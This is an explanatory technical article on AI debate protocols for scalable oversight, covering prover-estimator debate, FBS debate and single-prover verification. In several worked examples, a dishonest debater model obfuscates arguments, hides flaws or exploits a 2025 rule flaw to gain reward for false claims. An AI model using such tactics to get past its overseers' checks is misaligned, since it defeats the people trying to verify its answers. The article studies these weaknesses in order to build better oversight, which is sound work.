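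These odds are fair only if Alice doesn't know where the flaw is. A commenter on their post asked what happens if she knows and Bob doesn't. She would lead the debate to the false subclaim, say 98/99 was too high, and earn almost the full stake for exposing a flaw in her own argument. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have access to the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if the two are similar and Bob can see either her context or her internal reasoning. If she is a much stronger model, or a very different one, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

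### Predictions that Alice can't refute

Real arguments rarely contain exactly one false subclaim, with every subclaim equally likely to be the false one. Alice and Bob may each have good reasons to doubt some subclaims more than others. The general proof must therefore define what counts as a good probability for someone who can't work out the truth.

Prover-estimator debate adapts a test from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions about single events, such as whether a particular patient will survive for five years. If the prediction is 70%, nobody can repeat the patient's life to check it. The test is whether an observer with limited computing power can tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn according to the predictions. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient test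 can separate the two groups. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of one half is wrong about every patient, yet no efficient observer can refute it.

Bob is the predictor in the debate, and Alice is the observer. Let *x* be the situation in some round, including the question, the current claim and its subclaims. Let *g*(*x*) be the correct answers to the subclaims and *h*(*x*) Bob's joint distribution over them. A test *f* looks at the situation, a set of answers and Bob's distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are δ-indistinguishable from the truth if every test *f* that needs only a small amount of computation and a few calls to Alice satisfies

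|E[*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*)) with *z* = *g*(*x*)] − E[*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*)) with *z* drawn from *h*(*x*)]| < δ.

Both averages run over all the questions that the developer might ask. Alice's reward in a round is itself such a test, since computing it takes only her bet, her choice of subclaim and the agreed rule. This limits what she can earn in two steps:

1. Replace the answers drawn from Bob's distribution with the correct ones. By the definition, this changes Alice's average reward by less than δ.
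2. With the correct answers, the agreed rule gives the correct value of the current claim. Alice's reward now depends only on how well she predicted the error in Bob's earlier figure for that claim. But that figure came from his distribution in the previous round, which she can't tell from the truth either, so she earns less than δ from this prediction.

Alice therefore earns less than 2δ on average in any round, whatever she does. The same reasoning applies to the judge's question. The copy without context always gives the same passage for the same part of the argument, so Bob has a fixed fact to predict.

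The remaining reward is for the first answer. It is proportional to how often a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with Alice. Because she can't tell those draws from the truth, they agree with her almost exactly as often as she is right. So when Bob plays well, Alice can earn a significant reward only by being correct.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of indistinguishability by how much the observer may see. An auditor of a hospital's predictions might see only the patients' files and outcomes, or also the prediction for each patient. At the third level, the auditor may also ask for predictions about other patients, and at the fourth, read the program's code. Alice is at the second level, since she sees Bob's figures for the debate in progress. At this level, the predictor only has to be larger than the tests by a factor of about 1/δ². At the third level, Dwork and colleagues'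 bound has 1/δ² in the exponent. The proof for prover-estimator debate therefore doesn't cover a version with cross-examination, where Alice could question copies of Bob about claims outside the debate.

### Building such a Bob by correction

It isn't obvious that Bob can find indistinguishable probabilities without first solving the problem. The proof constructs them by starting from complete ignorance and correcting only the errors that Alice could notice. The method is online gradient descent, a standard algorithm that takes a small step against the current error, then looks for the next one:

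1. Give every combination of answers the same probability. With nine subclaims, that is 1/512 each.
2. Look for a test, built from calls to Alice, whose average differs by at least δ between Bob's answers and the correct ones.
3. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces this difference, and adjust them so that they still add up to 1.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

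For instance, suppose Bob starts by giving each paper an even chance of supporting the claim. Alice can identify papers with very small samples, and only 20% of those support it. A test that looks for small samples and a supporting answer then shows that Bob's estimates for these papers are too high, and the correction lowers them. His estimates are still too low for the small-sample papers that do support the claim, but he has to fix that only if Alice can tell which ones they are.

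The process ends because the tests eventually find no more errors. According to the standard guarantee for this algorithm, the average difference after *T* corrections is at most 3√(2^*q*) / √*T*. Each correction requires a difference of at least δ, so there can be at most 9 · 2^*q* / δ² corrections, or about 46 million with nine subclaims and a δ of 0.01. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible tests, which matters because that number grows enormously with the size of the model.

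Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because step 2 compares Bob's answers with the correct ones, and finding those could take exponential time. The procedure only proves that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large. The finished Bob doesn't need the correct answers. He consists of the list of corrections, which he applies in order by calling Alice on the current case. In practice, a developer would train Bob and hope to get something similar. The corrections come from tests built from one particular Alice, so she has to commit to a strategy first.

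### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem (6.1 in the paper) combines these results. It applies to questions from some distribution, with arguments of width *q* and depth *d*.

**Completeness.** Suppose that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up for all but a fraction γ of the questions, and that her argument is ρ-stable for all but a fraction γ. Then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob, on all but a fraction 2γ of the questions.

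**Soundness.** For every Alice and every η above 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward over all questions below

P[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

η combines the small amounts that Alice can still earn in each round. Bob's size is O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²), where *n* is the length of the question and each unit of size may include one call to Alice. Because *q* appears in the exponent, the theorem is useful only if each split has a small, fixed number of subclaims.

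Completeness requires that Alice know the answers and have a stable argument, while soundness requires neither. A dishonest Alice therefore gains nothing by choosing a fragile argument or subclaims that nobody can solve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

The second theorem, 6.2, applies this to training. It assumes that Alice can answer all subclaims on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the questions, that her arguments are stable on at least the same fraction, and that Bob is strong enough to keep η at ε/ρ^(*d*+1). The revised proof shows that Alice then answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions incorrectly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where neither debater could gain more than ε/ρ^(*d*+1) by switching strategies. If ε is 1%, she is right more than 95% of the time.

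The proof compares Alice's reward at equilibrium with the reward she could get by switching to honesty. Suppose she is wrong on a fraction *w* of the questions. By soundness, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below (1 − *w*)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, and his equilibrium strategy does almost as well. By completeness, she could get about (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(*d*+1) by being honest. If *w* were 5ε or more, she would gain too much by switching for this to be an equilibrium.

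The theorem describes where training can settle, but it does not show that training will get there. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that agents trained on prover-estimator games converged to degenerate strategies instead.

If training does settle, the developer can estimate Alice's accuracy from her average reward. In the worked debate, an honest and correct answer earns 0.111. If Alice averages 0.1 against a Bob who keeps η to 0.001, then by the soundness bound she must be right on at least (0.1 − 0.001) × 9, or about 89%, of the questions. But an average of 0.2 would mean that Bob's probabilities are poor, since Alice earned 0.244 when he gave a true claim a probability of 0.4. Her reward would then no longer measure how often she is right.

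## Where prover-estimator debate rejects true claims or costs too much

The reward for honesty is guaranteed only if Alice's argument is as stable as the developer assumed when setting the reward ratio. In the debate about nine papers, ρ was 3 and the ratio was 1/3, so every lie reduced Bob's total reward. With the same ratio but a more fragile argument, lying would increase his total reward.

### A true claim with twenty subclaims

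Suppose a claim is true only if all 20 of its subclaims are true, and Alice knows that they all are. The depth is still 1, so the stakes are still 1/9, 1/3 and 1. If Bob is honest, Alice earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

If Bob says 0.4 instead, Alice earns only 0.044 for her first answer. To stay consistent, he says there is a 60% chance that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This gives every subclaim a probability of 0.97. The drawn answers make the claim true 40% of the time, which matches his first figure, so Alice earns nothing on average in that round. She then picks a subclaim, says 0.97 is too low, and earns 0.03 when the judge confirms the subclaim, for a total of 0.074. Bob does even better by saying 0.

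| Alice's average reward | Bob is honest | Bob says 0.4 | Bob says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (stake 1/9) | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Twenty subclaims (stake 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's question (stake 1) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.05 |

In this protocol, rejecting a true claim means giving Alice too small a reward for it. A developer who saw an average reward of 0.05 could conclude only that she was right at least 45% of the time, even if she was always right.

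At depth 1, Bob benefits from lying once the claim needs more than nine subclaims. In longer debates, he benefits with fewer subclaims per level. With three levels of five subclaims each, he can shrink his lie by a factor of 5³ = 125 before the judge sees it, while the first stake is 1/81 of the last. He still benefits from lying because he saves 1/81 of the lie and loses only 1/125.

The developer can restore the guarantee by lowering the ratio to 1/20. The stakes become 1/400, 1/20 and 1, and Bob now loses 0.031 if he says 0.4, compared with 0.0025 if he is honest. But Alice also earns only 0.0025 for a correct answer. In the chain version of the running example, where ρ is 99 and the depth is 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/99⁴, or about one hundred-millionth of the final stake. In the evidence version it is 1/256.

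### Proofs and other chains

A mathematical proof fails if one line is false, so its ρ at each split is the number of parts that must hold. When a commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes answered that their definition excluded any structure in which errors accumulate, including proofs. The revised definition assigns such arguments a value of ρ, but the reward shrinks as ρ grows.

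Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard rejecting these arguments as the safe kind of error. The developer loses a useful training example when a true argument gets too little reward, but giving a false argument full reward would train Alice to obfuscate.

The protocol has little basis for distinguishing a chain of 99 true subclaims from one in which a single subclaim is false and nobody knows which. An honest Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 98/99 in the false case, and a dishonest Bob can do the same in the true case. On the judge's question, Alice then gains 1/99 on average when the chain is true and nothing when it is false. Any protocol that rewarded her well for the true chain would have to rely on some other difference between the two.

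In a literature review, it makes sense to distrust an argument that a tiny change in one fuzzy judgement can overturn. This makes less sense for a proof, where a competent judge can be almost certain about each line. Fully formal proofs don't need debate, because a program can check them, but proofs written for human readers fall between formal proofs and literature reviews.

Rewriting a chain to make it stable can leave Alice with subclaims she can't answer, so the completeness guarantee also requires that she be able to answer them. For example, Irving mentioned a known algebraic method that encodes a problem as a polynomial, so that its values at many points all carry evidence about the answer. Alice would have to know those values, and she usually has no way to compute them.

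### The 2025 theorem and its correction

The first preprint, from June 2025, used majority voting instead to try to make the protocol work for chains, and defined stability differently. The July 2026 revision acknowledges that the earlier version's main theorem was wrong.

Both definitions concern how far the claim's probability can move when the subclaim probabilities are slightly off. The 2025 definition used conditional probabilities, so each subclaim's probability had to be within ε of the truth whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims were. The 2026 definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the overall chance that each subclaim is true, and does not restrict how the errors occur together.

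In the evidence version, suppose Bob's figures for the 66 supporting papers are each off by ten percentage points, and overturning the majority takes 17 wrong answers. Under the 2025 definition, each paper has at most a 10% chance of coming out wrong, even if the previous ten came out wrong, so 17 errors almost never occur together. Under the 2026 definition, Bob can make exactly 17 papers come out wrong in 39% of the draws and none in the rest, and each paper is still wrong only 10% of the time.

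| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be close to the truth | Each probability, given any earlier answers | Each overall probability |
| Errors can all occur together | No | Yes |
| Values of ρ | Below 1 | 1 or more |
| Evidence version, errors of 10 points | Claim wrong in about 1 draw in 4,900 | Claim wrong in up to 39% of draws |
| Chain of 20, errors of 3 points | Claim wrong in up to 46% of draws | Claim wrong in up to 60% of draws |

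The 2025 rules also used conditional probabilities for the figure Alice disputed in the next round. A small example, not from the paper, shows how she could exploit this.

Alice falsely claims that two statements are both true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and says the two statements are equally likely to be the false one. The generator then draws "true" for statement A. Given that answer, Bob's probability for statement B has to be 0. But the draw is not evidence about the world, so B is still true half the time. Alice picks B, says 0 is too low, and earns 0.5 on average. If the generator draws "false" for A, Bob's probability for B is 1, and she earns 0.5 on average by saying it is too high.

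Bob loses least if he raises his first probability to 1/4 and treats the two statements as independent. Alice's later bets are then fair, but she still gets a quarter of the reward for a correct answer, even though she is wrong every time. According to the 2025 theorem, a large enough Bob should be able to push this reward as close to zero as the developer likes. With marginal probabilities, Bob's probability for B is 1/2 whatever the generator draws for A, and neither bet earns anything.

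The revision also raised the reward for honesty. The 2025 reward ratio was ε(1 − ρ)/4, which is 1/80 when ε is 0.1 and ρ is 1/2. At depth 3, the 2025 rules guaranteed an honest and correct Alice only about one 45-millionth of the final stake, while the 2026 rules guarantee her 1/256.

### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 voting method replaces each question to the judge with several questions about independent pieces of evidence and takes the majority answer. It repeats this vote at every level of the argument, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. With five votes at each of three levels, every original step needs 5³ = 125 pieces of evidence.

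Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that no number of questions to the judge can establish that the evidence is independent. They added that this matters for safety, whereas stability by itself affects only usefulness. The voting method changes the question under debate, and the new question has the same answer as the original only if the evidence is independent enough.

A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens when the evidence is correlated. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols and asked specialists to check the argument. In the post's example, all the evidence depends on one hidden assumption, so every piece fails if that assumption is wrong.

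Suppose 99 papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in 10²¹. If they all share one flaw that makes them wrong together, the chance is 10%, however many papers there are. Checking papers one at a time won't reveal the difference, because each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong in both cases.

Weak correlation between errors also limits what extra evidence can add. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* calculates that with a correlation of 0.01, 99 papers are worth about 50 independent votes, and no amount of evidence is worth more than 100.

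The objection succeeds as intended against the 2025 definition. It doesn't refute the theorem about voting, which assumes independence, but a developer can't tell whether the theorem applies. If the papers share a blind spot, one being wrong means that all the others are wrong too, which is as far from independence as possible.

The 2026 definition allows for errors that occur together. For a claim that needs support from 50 of 99 papers and has it from all 99, ρ is 99/50, so errors of ten percentage points can overturn the claim in at most 19.8% of draws. The blind spot overturns it in 10%. An adversary with the same error rate could overturn the claim more often by making only 50 papers fail at a time.

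With this protection, however, voting no longer rescues chains. Suppose each of the 99 links in a chain becomes a majority vote over five pieces of evidence. Bob needs to overturn only one link, so he picks one at random and makes three of its five votes fail. Each vote is then wrong with probability only 1/99 × 3/5 = 1/165, but Bob overturns the claim every time. So ρ is 165, compared with 99 for the original chain, which means voting makes the chain more fragile by the revised measure.

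Part of the objection survives under either definition, because stability describes how Bob's errors affect the verdict, given the correct answers about each paper. If 66 papers do support the modelling assumption but all used the same faulty dataset, the debate can work perfectly and still reward Alice for a false conclusion. The fault is then in the rule that a majority of papers is enough.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same Alice, and not relying on a vote when the correlation is too high. The post acknowledges that a patient adversary could first build a record of debates with low correlation. Another option is to debate whether the evidence is independent, but that debate would need its own evidence.

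### What the estimator costs

The judge still answers one question per debate, so Bob has to do the remaining computation. The bound on his size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, because the proof constructs him to handle every combination of true and false answers. With nine subclaims, that factor is about 134 million. With 99, it is 2²⁹⁷, or about 10⁸⁹, which is too large for any computer to handle.

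This is an upper bound from one construction, and a trained Bob might need far less. In the comments, Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related problems, asked Barnes whether she doubted the result because the proof's Bob was too inefficient to matter in practice. The theorem can't settle whether a Bob in practice would be that inefficient, since it only shows that some Bob of this size exists.

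Splitting the claim into smaller groups reduces the factor but makes the argument less stable. Alice could sort the 99 papers into 11 groups of nine, with six supporting papers in each. She would then claim that at least 10 groups contain at least five supporting papers, which guarantees 50 in total. The factor drops to 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. But ρ is 5.5 for the groups and 3 for the papers within each group. Together they multiply an error by up to 16.5, compared with 3.9 when Bob considers all 99 papers at once.

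Accuracy adds to the cost. The theorem about training requires Bob to keep η, the extra reward that Alice can still collect, at ε/ρ^(*d*+1). Since the bound on his size contains 1/η², it grows in proportion to

ρ^(2(*d*+1)) / ε².

Checking the full argument takes *q*^*d* steps. In a deep debate, Bob's bound can grow more slowly than that only if ρ² is less than *q*. The paper does not state this condition, which comes from substituting the accuracy required by one theorem into the size bound of the other.

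| | ρ² | *q* | Can the bound show a saving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 papers support, 5 needed | 9 | 9 | No |
| 9 of 9 papers support, 5 needed | 3.24 | 9 | Yes, in deep debates |
| Evidence version | about 15 | 99 | Yes, in deep debates |
| Chain version | 9,801 | 99 | No |

If all nine papers support the claim, ε is 1%, and the question length and the unstated constant in the bound are set to 1, Bob's bound falls below the work required for a full check only after 38 levels, when the full argument has about 10³⁶ steps. In the evidence version at depth 3, rounding ρ up to 4 gives 4⁸ = 65,536, compared with 970,299. Dividing by ε² raises this to about 655 million, before multiplying by the remaining factor of 2²⁹⁷.

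So for arguments of any realistic size, the theorem doesn't show that Bob needs less compute than a full check by machine. A developer who expects him to need less is relying on training to find a much more efficient Bob than the one in the proof.

### Guarantees on average, and against one Alice

Even if Bob needs only a manageable amount of compute, the soundness guarantee applies to a distribution of questions as a whole, not to each question. With ε at 1%, Alice may be wrong on nearly 500 out of 10,000 questions at equilibrium, and the theorem allows all of those errors to be about the same topic. The guarantee also doesn't cover questions from a different distribution, such as harder ones that users ask after training.

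A single reward is therefore weak evidence of whether a single answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the reward as imperfectly correlated with correctness. In the first preprint, they wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but left making that belief precise as an open question. The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, changes the rules and achieves a guarantee for each question on the same class of problems.

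Bob's strategy also depends on the Alice he faces, in what Li and colleagues call "a potentially complicated way". Suppose Bob has learned to lower his estimates for small-sample papers and now meets a version of Alice that can recognise fabricated data. His estimates for the fabricated papers were already too high, but this Alice can tell and bet against them, so Bob has to learn a new correction.

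In prover-estimator debate, a Bob who was good enough at the end of training is not guaranteed to remain so after the developer fine-tunes or replaces Alice. The first preprint recommends several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt to each change she makes. In doubly-efficient debate with fixed answers, by contrast, Bob can compare records in the same way against every Alice.

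### Barnes's objection

In a 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. She also called the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading. She expected the authors to change it, but the title is the same in the 2026 revision.

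Pfau asked Barnes why she didn't regard the result as more significant, since it showed that obfuscation has to threaten only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, because ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough for soundness. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original write-up.

The prime example supports her. If *x* is composite, Alice no longer gains by claiming that none of the 99 intervals contains a factor. If *x* is prime, the same argument is true, but it still depends on all 99 subclaims. At a reward ratio suited to stable arguments, Bob can reject it with little loss of reward, so Alice needs a different argument to earn her full reward.

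Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. One is that it may rarely arise in practice. Her method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for arbitrary claims, or debaters might usually have a short and stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that learns to translate a language without any translated texts. It may translate a sentence correctly without having a compact argument for the translation that a person could follow.

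She also hopes for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians can quickly recognise a false lemma in the proof behind a primality test, but they can't quickly find which interval contains a factor. Stability doesn't capture this difference, because both arguments are chains.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He and Brown-Cohen had written in their post that the paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice". Irving said that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. His team hoped to build datasets that would test for it and to see more debates with human participants.

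Pfau proposed one such dataset, in which the debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem but the judge doesn't. The judge has to decide whether the proof uses some other named theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps won't answer the question. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

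## Testing how fragile an argument is before debating it

Prover-estimator debate lets a fragile argument go ahead at a reduced reward. In FBS debate, the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob computes the sensitivity of each split before he and Alice debate any part of it, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity is too high. The protocol is named after fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ.

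The protocol also no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. In the running example, guessing exposed a false claim fairly quickly in the evidence version and almost never in the chain version. FBS debate prescribes guessing as Bob's strategy and excludes arguments for which guessing would take too long.

### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining subclaims, the depth *d* and an upper limit ρ on the sensitivity. Then:

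1. Alice says whether the claim is true or false.
2. She splits it into *q* subclaims and says of each one whether it is true or false. If these answers don't imply her answer to the claim, she loses.
3. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at her answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the calculation in step 3. This subclaim becomes the new claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.
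5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there have been *d* splits. The judge then decides the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

The judge answers one question per debate, and in the running example Alice writes 297 subclaims with an answer to each. Bob never says which subclaims he doubts. Li and colleagues also allow the agreed rule to exclude ways of splitting a claim whose logic people can't easily confirm, and Alice loses if she proposes one.

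### Two linear programs for one number

A linear program finds the largest or smallest possible value of a weighted sum when the variables must satisfy linear inequalities. Here the inequalities concern sensitive blocks. A set *B* of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, reverses the verdict on the claim. If 66 of 99 papers support the modelling assumption, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves only 49 in support.

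The primal program gives every sensitive block a weight *w*_*B*:

maximise Σ *w*_*B* over all sensitive blocks, where every *w*_*B* ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

Suppose the largest possible total is 4. Dividing all the weights by 4 turns them into probabilities for drawing a block. Reversing the answers in the drawn block always overturns the claim, but any particular answer is reversed at most a quarter of the time. With a total of 99, each answer would be wrong at most about 1% of the time, yet the claim would always be wrong. A dishonest Bob hid his errors this way in prover-estimator debate.

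The dual program gives a weight *t*_*i* to every subclaim instead:

minimise Σ *t*_*i* over all subclaims, where every *t*_*i* ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims in it add up to at least 1.

The two linear programs have the same optimal value by strong duality, and this value is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability equal to its dual weight *t*_*i* divided by the sum of all the dual weights.

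To solve the programs for a majority with 66 of 99 papers in favour, we can arrange the supporting papers in a circle. Each of the 66 runs of 17 neighbouring papers is a sensitive block and gets a primal weight of 1/17. Every supporting paper belongs to 17 runs, so the weights at each paper add up to 1, and the primal total is 66/17. For the dual, each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 papers get 0. A sensitive block has to reverse at least 17 supporting papers, so its weight is at least 1. The dual total is also 66/17, or about 3.88. No primal total can exceed a dual total, so both solutions are optimal. Bob picks each supporting paper with probability 1/66 and ignores the papers that Alice has conceded.

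In a chain of 99 subclaims that must all hold, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each one a primal weight of 1 makes the total 99. In the dual, every subclaim needs a weight of at least 1, so the total is at least 99.

The sensitivity depends on both the rule and Alice's answers. If she says the chain fails because subclaim 40 is false, only reversing that answer would restore the claim, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob always picks subclaim 40. Under any limit, Alice can report a flaw in a proof if she knows where it is, but a low limit prevents her from defending a proof that has no flaws.

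Some subclaims can also matter more than others. Suppose a claim requires a certain dataset to be genuine and a majority of the 99 papers to support the claim, and 66 of them do. In the dual, the dataset has a weight of 1 and each supporting paper has a weight of 1/17, for a total of 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob therefore checks the dataset about 20% of the time, although it is only one of the 67 subclaims that Alice relies on.

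### Why guessing catches a false claim

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer to the main claim is wrong, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. The proof goes through the debate one round at a time.

Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and that she passes the checks in steps 2 and 3. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she has answered incorrectly. Bob doesn't know this set, but two facts about it are certain:

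- *B* contains at least one subclaim. If all her answers were correct, the rule would give the correct answer to the claim, and step 2 would have caught the mismatch.
- *B* is a sensitive block. Reversing her answers in *B* makes them all correct, so the rule then gives the correct answer to the claim, which is the opposite of hers.

The dual weights in *B* therefore add up to at least 1. All the weights together total at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim from *B* with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, Alice starts the next round committed to another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the chance that she has either failed a check or reached the judge with a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ^*d*.

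This proof does not depend on what either debater knows. An obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage, because Bob does not look for the flaw. Changing her list of supporting papers between debates does not help her either, because the bound applies to each debate separately.

### The running example

With 66 of 99 subclaims in favour at each of the three levels, Bob catches a false claim in about 1 in 59 debates, the same rate he achieved by guessing in the recursive game. If the judge makes no mistakes, one loss is again enough to reject the claim.

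| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Debates per catch, on average | Debates for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 hold, 50 needed | 1.98 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 66 of 99 hold, 50 needed | 3.88 | 58.5 | 174 |
| 50 of 99 hold, 50 needed | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| 99 of 99 hold, 99 needed | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

At one minute per question, 174 debates take the judge just under three hours, while checking every step would take eight years. A developer who sets the limit at 4 and doesn't want to rely on the exact sensitivity of Alice's splits needs 191 debates. In the last two rows, a limit of 4 ends the debate before it reaches the judge. Raising the limit to 99 would allow the chain, but random checking would then take the judge longer than reading the whole argument once.

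A single debate is very little evidence of whether Alice's claim is true, because she wins about 98% of the debates in which she defends a false claim of the evidence type. The developer therefore has to reward her for winning a whole series of debates.

A long series of debates also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a fallible person who questions one language model, accepts its claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after any failed one. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. They contrast this with the theory of debate, which treats the person's answer as correct by definition. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true steps, and the mistakes are independent, an honest Alice gets through all 174 debates only 17%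 of the time. If the judge wrongly rejects 0.1%, she gets through 84% of the time.

### What improves on prover-estimator debate

The guarantee now holds for each claim, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average. In FBS debate, 174 debates about one false claim have a 95% chance of exposing it, regardless of which other claims Alice was trained on.

Bob also no longer has to adapt to Alice. He computes the same weights whatever her strategy is, and he never states a probability that a subclaim is true.

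Li and colleagues say that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is strictly true for an Alice who knows a suitable argument for the correct answer, because she wins every debate. It is only loosely true for Bob, because if he happens to recognise a fabricated paper, he wins more often by choosing it than by sampling. The proof gives him a strategy that works against every Alice and almost certainly wins after enough repetitions.

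The class of claims stays the same, so Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate also applies here. For example, if the limit is 4, Alice loses with her list of 99 intervals whether *x* is prime or composite.

### When the linear program is expensive

The dual program has one inequality for every sensitive block. Nine subclaims have at most 511 blocks, which a computer can handle easily. With 99 subclaims there can be about 6 × 10²⁹, too many to list. If the rule is simple, Bob doesn't need the list. For a majority he can use the formula above. For many other rules he can start with a few blocks, solve the program for those, and look for the lightest sensitive block under the resulting weights. If it weighs less than 1, he adds it to the program and solves again.

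That search can be hard. Li and colleagues assume that the combining rule is simple and quick to run, but a quick rule may still be hard to analyse. If the rule is an arbitrary logical formula, even finding out whether any set of changes reverses the verdict can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known. Someone running the protocol should therefore use only rules such as "at least 50 of 99", or short combinations of them, and not let Alice write the rule.

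An accusation that a split is too sensitive needs its own check, because a dishonest Bob could otherwise accuse every argument. The check is easy because the primal program always has an optimal solution that uses at most *q* blocks, so Bob can support his accusation with at most 99 blocks and their weights. A computer program then checks that each block reverses the verdict, that the weights at each subclaim add up to at most 1, and that the total is above the limit.

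### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which concerns the number of questions that someone has to put to the human-judgement oracle. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, who can see Alice's entire tree of subclaims and talk to her as much as they like. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε, however people would answer the final questions, needs at least

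(1 − 2ε) · ρ^*d*

questions. For 95% accuracy, that is about 873,000 questions in the chain version. In the evidence version it is 53, provided that all the splits in the tree are equally sensitive. FBS debate uses 174, so no method under the same assumptions can improve on it by more than a factor of about 3.3.

To see why in the chain version, suppose all 970,299 steps are true and a checker asks *m* questions. Some step then has at most an *m*/970,299 chance of being asked about. Changing only that step to false makes the whole claim false, but unless the checker asks about it, they see the same answers as before and give the same verdict. For other rules, the proof uses the primal weights to choose a block of final answers that overturns the claim and that the checker is unlikely to ask about.

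The lower bound is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge answers one question about an argument of any length, because the bound also counts Bob's questions, including those he answers himself by predicting what a person would say. In doubly-efficient debate, he may have to go through all 970,299.

The bound assumes that all the final questions are different, which may not be true of a particular task. If all 99 parts of a chain rest on the same question, a single answer settles them. The theorem also applies to only one given tree. A claim that just 50 of 99 papers support may have another, less fragile argument, and Alice needs only one argument that passes.

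The remaining assumption is that nobody can learn anything about human judgement except by asking. In the proof, one answer can change without affecting the others. Real questions are often connected, and in the primality example the Miller-Rabin test uses these connections to avoid checking the intervals. Li and colleagues conclude that progress beyond their protocol requires relaxing this assumption. They consider it implausible that we could have something like the source code of human judgement, which the strongest classical methods would need, but they leave open whether a weaker relaxation might help.

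### Checking one AI system without an opponent

Once the combining rule is fixed, Bob only has to solve a linear program and draw a random number in FBS debate. Ordinary software can do both, so the protocol needs only one AI system, Alice. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, starts from the single-machine setting, partly because debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic.

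Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that a single prover can't handle every computation that consults an oracle. Their counterexample is a computation whose result depends on every one of many unpredictable oracle answers, as in the chain version. The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* therefore need one of two extra conditions.

#### Robust computations

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong, for every input and every choice of wrong answers. If the computation asks later questions on the basis of earlier answers, an early mistake may change those questions. The definition then counts only the mistakes themselves, not the later changes that follow from them. For such computations, one version of the protocol works like this:

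1. Alice carries out the entire computation, records every question and answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. After that she can't change any entry without being caught.
2. She gives a cryptographic proof that the recorded answers really do lead to the output she claims. Checking this proof takes very little time.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and a person answers the same questions to see whether the answers match.

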